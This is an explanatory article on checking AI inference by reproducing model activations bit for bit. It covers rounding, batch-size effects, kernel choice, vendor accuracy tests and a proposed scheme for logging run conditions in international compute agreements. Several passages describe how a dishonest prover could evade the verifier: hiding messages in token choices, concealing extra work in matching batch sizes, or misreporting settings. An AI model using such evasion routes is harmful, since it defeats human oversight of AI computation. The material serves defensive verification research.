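# Verifying AI inference by reproducing a model's activations bit for bit, and what must be reported to do it

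## What is being checked, and why re-running a model can give different numbers

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, turns a prompt into a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This usually happens on someone else's servers, and the person who sent the prompt sees only the reply. Inference verification is the study of how an outsider can check that the servers ran the model their operator names, with the settings the operator states. The most direct way is to run the computation again and compare the results. But a second run often gives slightly different numbers even when nobody has cheated, and much of the field concerns how to handle those differences.

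### The claim and the two parties

The claim to be checked has the form of an equation:

y = f(W, x, θ, s)

The input is x, the output is y, and W is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The sampling settings, θ, control how random the choice of each token is, and the seed, s, is the number that starts the random number generator. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) groups everything on the right-hand side except the input, along with the numerical precision of the arithmetic, into a "specification". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) writes the claim more briefly as f(x) = y. The prover makes the claim, and the verifier, an outside party, checks it.

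Besides the output text, a verifier can compare the activations, the long series of intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. The model uses the last of these to compute the logits, one score for each possible next token. Two different models may well give the same short answer to an easy question, but they are very unlikely to have the same activations down to the last bit.

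The question arises in several settings, with different stakes. A customer may buy access to an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). The vendor has a reason to cut costs, for instance by quantizing the weights (storing them in fewer bits), and the customer can run a separate copy to compare. A company may also check its own servers, where the concern is bugs rather than dishonesty.

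Verification is hardest between states. If rival governments agreed to restrain AI development, each would want to know what the other's data centres were computing. Cankaya addresses this setting and assumes a covert adversary, a party that cheats only when it expects not to be caught. The prover reports its computations, and the verifier later picks some of them to re-run. Small unexplained differences matter much more here than to a customer, because a prover could hide messages in its choice of tokens, or add unreported work to a server, and blame the resulting discrepancies on rounding.

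### Uneven vendors and unnoticed bugs

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025 and then received complaints about the model's tool calls, the structured requests a model outputs to run an outside program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's official service. The main measure is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the vendor's tool calls that the official service also made, and R is the share of the official service's tool calls that the vendor also made. Moonshot AI considers a score above 80% acceptable. In the results of 15 November 2025 for the K2 0905 version, the vendor Groq scored 69.52% and Nebius 50.60%. The tool also measures the share of tool calls that fit the required format, which ranged from 71.96% to 100% across vendors.

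The threshold is as low as 80% because the official service's own results vary between runs. In Moonshot AI's repeated tests, agreement between the service's results averaged 84% on K2 0905 and 76% on the later K2 Thinking. The requests used random sampling, so a vendor with a faultless installation would score about the same, and a modest fault could go unnoticed.

A poor score is also weak evidence of cheating. The two open-source inference engines in the same test, vLLM and SGLang, produced correctly formatted calls only 76.00% and 73.13% of the time. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a standard installation on which K2's tool calling was at first broken. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader successor to the tool, traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark results for K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings and reports widespread differences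 between vendors. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers of eight GPUs each.

The problem persists in newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published on 9 November, compares 103 vendor endpoints for six open-weight models with the company's own reference copies. It tests tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, and counts an endpoint as below the reference when its whole 95% confidence interval lies under the reference score. By that standard, 24 of the 103 fell short. The share varied by model, with 2 of 12 endpoints falling short for Kimi K3, 10 of 26 for GLM-5.3, and none of 22 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the causes were mundane, such as caps on output length that cut off the model's reasoning, request timeouts, and faulty handling of tool calls. The company could not observe a cause for one endpoint.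 *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) gives a starker example from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to competing vendors. On 7 September, DeepSeek's own endpoint for its V4 Flash model scored 81.3% on a tool-calling test, while DigitalOcean's scored 58.4% with the same weights.

Benchmarks of this kind measure the quality of a model's answers and don't check the equation. The Artificial Analysis reference for GLM-5.3 Flash uses 8-bit weights, and the three endpoints that serve 4-bit weights were statistically in line with it. That is reassuring for a buyer who wants accurate answers, but 4-bit weights are a different W. A vendor serving them while claiming to serve 8-bit weights would have passed the test.

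Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows that a company can have similar trouble with its own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three overlapping bugs in the service behind its Claude models:

- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
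- **Corrupted output.** A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Some users who had asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- **Faulty token selection.** New code, also deployed in late August, exposed a compiler bug in the step that finds the most probable tokens. The step sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

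Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August and was still rolling back changes on 12 September. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations users had complained about. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause. Re-running a sample of requests on a trusted installation could have exposed at least the two token-level bugs, if that installation did not have them too.

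Some complaints have nothing to do with inference in this sense. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the Claude Code product caused a later episode, in March and April 2026. The changes did not affect the model's weights or the API, so a check of the computation alone would have found nothing wrong.

### From prompt to token

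A forward pass is one run of the model. Each token enters as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model that Cankaya uses for testing, has 36 such layers. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a final multiplication produces the logits.

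The server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores some of the results for each token, known as keys and values, in a cache. In decode, it generates the reply with one forward pass for each new token, looking up the stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. Both stages use the same formulas, but the matrices have different shapes. For a batch of four prompts of 1,000 tokens each, the main matrices have 4,000 rows in prefill and four in decode.

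Once the reply exists, a verifier can feed the prompt and reply into the model together and get the logits for every position in a single prefill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode. Feeding in the prover's tokens, a practice called teacher-forcing, also keeps the two runs on the same text. But the prover computed the reply by decode, which uses different matrix shapes, and this alone can change the last bits of the results.

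Servers also process many requests together in a batch. Under continuous batching, requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size can change from one token of a reply to the next. *Vosti* (2026) lists other ways an engine can compute the same output differently. It may split a long prompt into chunks, reuse stored results when two prompts begin the same way (prefix caching), or check several guessed tokens in one pass (speculative decoding). All of these techniques exist for speed and should not change the results, but they alter the shapes of the matrices or how the work is divided.

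Sampling then turns the logits into a token. With greedy decoding, or temperature 0, the engine takes the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures it adds randomness. Top-k and top-p settings may first remove unlikely tokens, and then many engines, vLLM among them, use the Gumbel-Max method:

token = the i for which ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ is largest

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and gᵢ is a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The seed determines every gᵢ, so two runs with the same seed, settings and logits must choose the same token. If two runs with the same seed and settings choose different tokens, their logits must differ.

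### How the order of addition changes a sum

The logits differ because computers round. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that gives each number 8 significant bits, 7 of them stored and a leading 1 that is implied. BF16 can represent every whole number up to 256, but from 256 to 512 the representable numbers are 2 apart. The sum 256 + 1 = 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last stored bit is 0, which is 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s to each other first gives the correct answer, 258.

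| Order | First addition | Second addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (256 + 1) + 1 | 257, rounds to 256 | 257, rounds to 256 | 256 |
| 256 + (1 + 1) | 2, exact | 258, exact | 258 |

Unlike ordinary addition, the floating-point addition that computers use for such numbers is not associative, so the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers, whose true total is zero, 10,000 times in random order. He got 102 different totals, even though he used a much more precise format than BF16.

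GPUs reduce these errors by keeping running sums in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits, and rounding to BF16 when they store the result. The remaining errors are far smaller than those in the table, but they still pass through dozens of layers to the logits.

The most probable token is usually the same anyway, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two BF16 runs of the same question. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After that, the two replies contain different words, and each later token is based on different preceding text.

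The same paper reports the effect on test scores. Its experiments used greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in BF16, accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. With all arithmetic in FP32, neither varied on that test. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points and accuracy varies more than it would on a larger test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point.

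### Why the order of addition changes

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products, often thousands of them, and the kernel determines the order in which they are added, called the reduction order. A typical kernel divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores, which computes each sum in the tile from start to finish.

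This arrangement leaves cores idle when the output is small. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024-by-1,024 output divided into 128-by-128 tiles uses only 64 cores, while the main version of the H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 132. The usual remedy is a "split-K" kernel, which breaks every sum into parts, has different cores add up the parts, and then combines the partial results. This uses more of the cores but regroups the additions, as in the second row of the table.

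Standard libraries switch between such kernels automatically, based on the number format, the library version and the shapes of the matrices, which include the batch size. Attention has the same problem when it sums over cached tokens. A kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 when the server has few requests, and into fewer, larger groups when other requests are already using the cores. The bits of one reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

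Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this with a single matrix multiplication. It multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, then multiplied all 2,048 rows by the second matrix at once and took the first row of the result. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, in sums whose individual terms run to about a million. Each method gave the same result every time it was repeated.

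Other conditions have similar effects. Tensor parallelism splits each layer's arithmetic across several GPUs and adds the partial results, so the number of GPUs affects how the additions are grouped. The circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix add the products in an order that is fixed in hardware and differs between GPU generations. A new library version may include new kernels or new rules for choosing among them.

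### Nondeterminism and dependence on conditions

People in the field often call all of this "nondeterminism", but the word covers two different things. Let a be the activations and c the conditions of a run, meaning its hardware, software and batch sizes. Then

a = g(W, x, c)

where x includes the tokens generated so far. A computation is nondeterministic if a can change while W, x and c all stay the same. If a changes only when c does, the computation is repeatable and merely depends on its conditions. To a user the two look alike, since the user cannot see c.

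Real nondeterminism on a GPU comes mainly from atomic addition, in which parallel threads add to one number in whatever order they arrive. Suppose 100 cores each add one number to the same total. The hardware ensures that every number is added once, but the order depends on which cores finish first. Kernels can usually avoid this with little slowdown, either by having one core compute each whole sum or by splitting the 100 numbers into five groups of 20 and combining the five subtotals in a fixed order.

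Researchers have disagreed about why users see different outputs. Yuan and colleagues write that the order of summation depends on how the GPU schedules its threads, which would make the differences truly random. Thinking Machines Lab quotes them and argues that this explanation is incomplete. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, and it says that a language model's forward pass needs no atomic additions. It attributes the differences mainly to the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. The lab also sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used kernels whose results do not depend on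 batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

The evidence favours Thinking Machines Lab. The 12 configurations that Yuan and colleagues compared differ in hardware, number of GPUs and batch size, so dependence on these conditions is enough to explain their results. More recent papers draw the same distinction. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls atomic additions "uncommon" in modern inference and treats variation with the batch as a separate problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a batch can give the same result every time it is run, but a request's result may still change if the server puts it in a different batch.

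Cankaya found exceptions in some models with integer-quantized weights, where repeated runs gave different results, and traced this to atomic additions in particular kernels. The content of the other requests in the batch may also matter. In Cankaya's experiments it never affected the request under study, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that it can in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, and limits on the capacity of those parts can make one request's path depend on what the others contain. For such a model, c would have to include the other requests themselves, because a verifier who knew only how many there were might not be able to reproduce the run.

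## The case for recording a run's conditions and reproducing every bit

If a model's activations depend on the conditions of a run and not on chance, a prover can record those conditions, and a verifier who recreates them should get exactly the same activations. Cankaya, a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued for this approach in June 2026. Cankaya's paper won a Best Paper award at a workshop on technical AI governance at that year's ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

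### Recording conditions instead of allowing a tolerance

An auditor who believes that GPU arithmetic is inherently noisy must accept approximate matches, and a dishonest prover can then hide messages or unreported work within the tolerance. Statistical tests can limit how much information a prover smuggles out this way, but in Cankaya's view they cannot reduce it to zero. Exact replay allows no tolerance, so any mismatch fails the check.

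An operator could also get reproducible numbers by switching to kernels that produce the same bits at any load. Cankaya's proposal leaves the engine unchanged to avoid the slowdown that early versions of these kernels caused. The prover records the GPU model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes while the server runs, and recording it takes one integer per forward pass. The verifier then re-runs a random sample of the work, either on the same kind of GPU or with an emulator.

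This scheme uses rounding errors as evidence. Different GPUs and libraries round differently, so a match to the last bit suggests that the prover used the hardware and software it reported. But the scheme only works if the engines people already use give the same bits every time under the same conditions, and most of Cankaya's experiments test whether they do.

### Repeated runs under fixed conditions

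Cankaya tested two widely used open-source packages, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, on NVIDIA GPUs rented from the cloud providers RunPod and Vast.ai. Cankaya did not modify the packages and did not turn on the determinism settings in PyTorch, the machine-learning library beneath them, or CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs. The prompts were ordinary text, typically 10,000 tokens long, with a few longer ones as stress tests. To compare two runs, Cankaya took a list of numbers from each and computed the L2 distance between the lists:

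d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

The distance is zero only if every number in one list equals its counterpart in the other. For Transformers, the lists held log-probabilities (the logarithms of the model's token probabilities), key vectors from the attention cache, and sometimes hidden states (the activations passed from one layer to the next). For vLLM, they held only log-probabilities, because its public interface does not expose the rest. A zero distance between log-probabilities alone is slightly weaker evidence, since a difference in an early layer could in principle be lost to rounding before it reaches the output. Cankaya used teacher-forcing when comparing decode under different conditions.

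In both prefill and decode, repeated runs had a distance of exactly zero when Cankaya kept these conditions the same:

- the GPU model
- the software, including the attention code
- the quantization format and its kernel
- the degree of tensor parallelism
- the inputs, including the batch they were in

The tests covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models in formats from 16-bit floating point down to 4-bit integers, and the only exceptions were among the integer formats. The mixture-of-experts models Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM-4.6 and a small DeepSeek coding model also gave identical log-probabilities on repeated vLLM runs, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens and each layer split across several GPUs. Splitting a layer made the test more demanding because it adds a sum across GPUs that could have come out differently each time.

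Different cards of the same model also produced identical results. The results from an 80 GB A100 on RunPod matched those from one on Vast.ai, even though one card was the PCIe version and the other the SXM version, which connect to the server differently. The two cards may also have had different cores switched on, because manufacturers routinely disable defective cores and sell the chip with a lower count. Cankaya's explanation is that every unit of a product has the same number of active cores, and that the order of addition inside the matrix circuits is part of the chip's design.

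The test that Cankaya reports in most detail repeated a run ten times on each of seven GPUs. Ten runs are too few to detect a rare hardware fault, but enough to detect a kernel that adds numbers in random order. Such a kernel does this many thousands of times in a single forward pass, so two runs would almost never match.

Other evidence also suggests that runs repeat exactly under the same conditions. Thinking Machines Lab had already found in 2025 that forward passes were repeatable. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes the documentation of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library. Within one version, the library's routines are designed to give the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture and number of cores. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert a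 text into a list of numbers for search. Repeated PyTorch runs were identical on GPUs and on ordinary processors, including an Apple M2, although the last digits changed with the batch size.

### Kernels that add in random order

The exceptions came from models with integer-quantized weights. A GPU has to convert such weights back to floating-point numbers before it can multiply with them, and engines have special kernels for the purpose. Cankaya isolated the problem with one model, Qwen3-8B, and two common methods of quantizing it, AWQ and GPTQ:

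| Quantization | Kernel | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ | vLLM's choice | identical |
| GPTQ | Marlin | identical |
| GPTQ | exllama (Marlin turned off) | different |

With Marlin off, vLLM fell back on a kernel called exllama, and the log-probabilities differed between runs in both prefill and decode. They differed because exllama, according to its source code, adds partial results to the output with atomic additions. The order of those additions depends on conditions no one controls exactly, such as which threads are waiting for memory, what is in the cache, and whether the chip has slowed down because of heat.

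In the repeated vLLM runs, only Kimi K2 Thinking failed to reproduce. Cankaya traced the failure to atomic additions in exllama, the kernel that converts the model's 4-bit weights, and describes such additions as rare in modern inference engines. Even if few kernels use them, many vendors serve K2 Thinking and could run into the problem. Thinking Machines Lab's statement that a forward pass doesn't need atomic additions still holds, since Marlin does the same job as exllama without them, but an engine may use them anyway.

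The kernel's name may not be enough to show whether a run is repeatable. Red Hat's *Environment variables*, a reference page for the company's version of vLLM, lists a setting that controls whether the Marlin kernel uses atomic additions for GPTQ and AWQ models. Two servers could therefore run the same kernel in the same version of vLLM, and only the one with atomic additions turned off would be repeatable. A prover's record would have to include such settings as well as version numbers.

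No record is enough to reproduce a run that used atomic additions, because the order in which the threads arrived is lost. A prover who wanted an excuse for mismatches could deliberately choose a kernel that uses atomic additions. Cankaya's later design for a complete verification system, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), deals with this by requiring provers to avoid arithmetic whose result depends on a race between threads. A verifier could enforce the rule fairly easily for inference by running the reported software several times and checking whether the results differ.

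### Different GPUs and software versions

Changing the GPU usually changes a model's activations. Cankaya ran a 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a 16-bit format on seven types of GPU, with a batch size of 1, and compared the hidden states from prefill. Each zero in this table is an exact match. The two versions of the A100 share a row because their results were identical, as do the three Hopper products.

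| | A100 (SXM4, PCIe) | A40 | H100 (NVL, PCIe), H200 | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A100 (SXM4, PCIe)** | 0 | 0.496 | 0.526 | 0.450 |
| **A40** | 0.496 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| **H100 (NVL, PCIe), H200** | 0.526 | 0.549 | 0 | 0.456 |
| **L40S** | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 | 0 |

The distances are absolute, not percentages. Each GPU gave the same hidden states in all ten runs, so the distances are fixed offsets rather than noise, and the A100 and the H100 would be 0.526 apart every time. Batches of two and four prompts showed the same pattern with slightly different distances.

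Cankaya attributes every non-zero distance to a change of architecture. The A40 complicates this a little because NVIDIA sells both it and the A100 as "Ampere" GPUs. But the two are different chip designs with different compute capability numbers (8.6 and 8.0), which are a better guide to architecture than the marketing name. The H100 and the H200 produced matching results, so a prover could report one and use the other without changing the distances.

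NVIDIA's guarantees are narrower than Cankaya's results. NVIDIA warns that the same matrix function with the same inputs may give different bits on different architectures, and its cuBLAS guarantee also requires the same number of cores. The PCIe version of the H100 has fewer active cores than the NVL version, so the guarantee doesn't cover the pair. Their bits matched in Cankaya's test, but the test covered only prefill with a single prompt length. The core count might affect the bits in decode, where kernels often split their sums to keep all the cores busy. A verifier is therefore safer using exactly the product that the prover reports.

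NVIDIA distinguishes three levels of determinism for parallel sums. At the lowest level, the result can change on every run. "Run-to-run" determinism means that one GPU always gives the same result, but another may give a different one. "GPU-to-GPU" determinism means that different GPUs also give the same result. According to Cankaya's results, ordinary inference without atomic additions is run-to-run deterministic.

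Software updates matter only when they change the kernels a model uses. Cankaya compared Qwen2.5-7B on A100s running CUDA 12.8 and 12.9, and the hidden states and key vectors were identical in all 29 layers sampled. The release notes for that update list no new cuBLAS kernels for the A100. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, however, the hidden states differed by 1–5% of their magnitude, and the error accumulated from layer to layer. (A footnote in the paper gives the later version as 12.0.) Cankaya attributes the difference to cuBLAS 12.0, whose release notes describe changes to its set of kernels that would affect which one it picks. That explanation is plausible, but Cankaya inferred it from the release notes and did not trace the kernels.

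Minor firmware differences did not change the results, and neither did pipeline parallelism, in which each GPU handles a different group of layers. Cankaya got the same results running Mistral Small 3 on one A100 as when dividing its layers among two or four. This is expected because the GPUs only pass finished activations along and never split a sum between them.

Cankaya roughly ranked the conditions that mattered by the size of their effect. The number format and quantization had the largest effect, followed by the attention code and then the GPU type. Batch size, tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode had the smallest effects, but even these are enough to make an exact replay fail.

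### The effect of batch size

To study batch size, Cankaya kept the first request in the batch unchanged and varied how many others were processed with it. Adding requests generally changed the first request's numbers, but in decode some adjacent batch sizes, such as four and five, gave identical results. Cankaya calls these groups of batch sizes "equivalence classes". For a given sequence length, the classes did not depend on the prompt, and they became rarer as sequences grew longer.

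Both facts follow from how the kernels work. In decode, the main matrices have one row for each request in the batch, and kernels are designed around certain sizes that suit the GPU's matrix circuits. A batch of four and a batch of five may therefore use the same kernel with the same reduction order. But attention also sums over all the tokens so far, and as their number grows, the engine may divide that sum differently for different batch sizes, so sizes that previously gave identical results no longer do.

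In prefill, the differences shrank as prompts grew longer. They disappeared first at the larger batch sizes, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size made no difference. A single 4,000-token prompt gives the GPU a matrix of 4,000 rows, which is large enough to keep the cores busy, and adding more prompts no longer changes which kernel the library picks.

This finding corrects a December 2025 post about similar experiments, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI*, which listed the batch size in prefill among the things that don't affect the results and the batch size in decode among those that do. Prompt length probably explains the disagreement, since the effect would have vanished at the 10,000 tokens typical of Cankaya's experiments. Cankaya cites OpenRouter figures that put the average prompt at about 5,400 tokens in late 2025, but many prompts are presumably far shorter,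 and for those the prover has to record the batch size in prefill too. Cankaya observed the 4,000-token threshold on particular models and GPUs, and a different matrix shape or library could change it.

Equivalence classes can let a prover hide work from the verifier. If batches of four and five give the same bits, a prover can report four requests, run five, and use the extra slot for unreported work. The same is true of long prompts in prefill. Long replies are harder to fake because such matches become rarer as the sequence grows.

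*Vosti* provides an independent check. It ran two small models on an H200 with the standard settings of vLLM and SGLang, changed one aspect of the run at a time, and compared complete sets of logits bit for bit. The table shows how many pairs matched.

| Engine and model | Different batch | Prompt split differently | Prefill instead of decode | Prefix cache used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
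| SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 156 of 296 | 50 of 90 | 59 of 384 | 4 of 14 |
| vLLM, Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, Gemma 3 4B | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |

The first column fits Cankaya's finding that a new batch only sometimes changes the bits. The third shows that a verifier who wants an exact match usually cannot check a whole reply in one prefill and must run the tokens through decode one at a time, as the prover's server did. The other two columns cover conditions Cankaya did not vary. Splitting a prompt into different chunks or reusing stored results for its opening often changed the logits, so a prover would need to record how the engine processed each prompt as well as how many requests it handled at once.

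*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces how the batch affects a request. An engine may use the batch to decide how many parts to split an attention sum into, which settings to use for a mixture-of-experts layer, and how to add up partial results from several GPUs. It is hard to predict which of these choices will change the bits. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 settings for the expert layers gave the same bits as the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. But for attention with a certain vector size, changing the tile width altered 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Nothing in the source code distinguishes the two cases, so the only way to find out which settings give the same bits is to measure them.

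These differences can also change the final answer. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a standard SGLang server, its answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They write that third parties cannot verify such an engine's output by re-running it. That is true of an ordinary customer, who never learns what else was in the batch, but Cankaya's proposal is for a setting where the prover must keep and disclose that information.

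It is less clear how much of the batch the prover needs to record. The proposal asks only for the number of neighbouring requests, because their text never affected the results in Cankaya's tests. *Signed but Steerable* reports an exception in ONNX Runtime, a general-purpose engine, when it ran embedding models with dynamic 8-bit quantization. Results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs, roughly 300,000 times the change that batch size alone caused in PyTorch's 32-bit arithmetic. This form of quantization uses one scale for a whole table of activations, including other requests' rows. An unusually large number in one request can therefore change how the engine rounds the activations of every other request in the batch. A language-model engine that set its scales this way would have the same problem.

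A request's position in the batch is another possible gap, since Cankaya always measured the request in the first position. Thinking Machines Lab says that most matrix libraries give the same result at every position, but that stream-k kernels do not, because they divide the sums differently for different parts of the output. Recording whole batches in their original composition, which Cankaya's system overview offers as an alternative to logging the batch size, covers both gaps. It takes more storage, and the verifier has to re-run every request in the batch to check one.

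### Whether one component can break the replay

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised a broader objection under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Exact replay requires every part of the system to be deterministic, including the framework, the math libraries, the communication between GPUs, the compiler's automatic tuning and every custom kernel. The commenter also said that some operations have no deterministic version, that much of the software is closed, so its users can't fix it, and that any update could break reproducibility without anyone noticing. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. The commenter expected this to slow down both honest and forbidden work, and so push both onto hardware that nobody monitors.

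Cankaya replied that inference is already normally deterministic under fixed conditions, citing Transformers, vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM. Anyone can test this by repeating a run, and in Cankaya's experiments only atomic operations had caused real nondeterminism. Determinism also makes training more stable, so developers have their own reason to want it. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the inference code for its V4 models fully deterministic. Cankaya added that a prover would have to reveal almost no trade secrets, because the verifier needs little more than the order of the additions. The commenter conceded the point for inference, calling it "less of a burden than I thought", but still objected for training.

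A single nondeterministic component is enough to prevent bit-for-bit reproduction, as the exllama kernel shows. The evidence suggests that inference uses few such components and that operators can replace them. Closed software is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a verifier with the same type of GPU can run the same program without its source code. Software updates are manageable if the verifier keeps every version the prover used during the audited period.

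Communication and automatic tuning need more care. Thinking Machines Lab notes that sums computed inside NVIDIA's network switches are deterministic on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, but on Hopper only with CUDA 12.8 or later. Automatic tuning times several kernels and keeps the fastest, so the same software could select different kernels each time it is tuned if their speeds are close. Neither would necessarily prevent a replay, but the prover would have to record which kernels the tuning selected, because a list of software versions would not include them.

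Training is harder to verify this way than inference. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, often uses atomic additions, including in parts of the widely used FlashAttention-3 code. Deterministic alternatives exist but can be slower. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common version of FlashAttention avoids atomic additions in the backward pass by doing 40% more arithmetic. The commenter adds that each training step depends on the ones before it, so a verifier cannot check a random sample with little computation. Cankaya tested only inference and suggests starting there, relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

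Even with perfect records, a mismatch would not prove that the prover cheated. According to the system overview, a failed check might come from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory or from a mistake in the verifier's software. A prover could therefore blame a real violation on a malfunction, but a verifier who treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya proposes extensive testing beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and an agreed procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until both sides can establish whether the cause was error or malice.

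## Reproducing GPU arithmetic on an ordinary processor

A verifier normally needs the prover's type of GPU to replay a run exactly, and may not own one. In a dispute between states, the verifier may also refuse to trust GPUs that the prover supplies. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore describes a design in which each side re-runs the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides cross-check the results. Ordinary processors (CPUs) are easy to buy from many sources, but they round differently from GPUs. Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that reproduces on a CPU every rounding step the GPU would have taken.

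A verifier could instead replay the run on whatever GPU is available and accept a small mismatch. To measure what this would miss, Cankaya replayed A100 runs on H100s and H100 runs on A100s, sometimes with a setting misreported. The table gives the resulting distance divided by the distance when all settings were correct and only the GPU differed. A ratio near 1 means the verifier could not tell the false setting from the change of GPU.

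| Misreported setting | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization method (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention code | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism | 0.90 | not tested |

A prover checked this way could hide extra requests by misreporting the batch size. An exact emulator would remove the difference between GPUs, so any remaining mismatch would come from the false batch size.

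### How a tensor core adds

CPUs and the general-purpose cores of a GPU follow the same standard, IEEE 754, for basic addition and multiplication, so a CPU can reproduce those operations directly if the programmer knows their order. But GPUs do most matrix multiplication in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices and add the products to a running total called the accumulator. Tensor cores do not follow the standard, and NVIDIA does not publish their exact rules. The emulator relies on rules inferred from experiments in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

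A tensor core computes a block of n products and the accumulator c in one operation:

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Computers store each number as a significand, usually between 1 and 2, multiplied by a power of two. For 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit result, the circuit works in five steps:

1. It multiplies each pair exactly. A product of two significands can be anything up to 4, and the circuit leaves it in that form.
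2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts every term to that exponent and cuts off all bits beyond a fixed number of fractional places.
4. It adds the shortened terms as whole numbers. This addition is exact, so the order within a block makes no difference.
5. It converts the total to FP32 and cuts off any bits that don't fit.

The block size and the number of fractional places depend on the GPU generation. The window also includes two integer bits to hold significands of up to 4.

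| GPU | Products per block | Fractional bits | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | 25 bits |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | 26 bits |
| H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | 27 bits |

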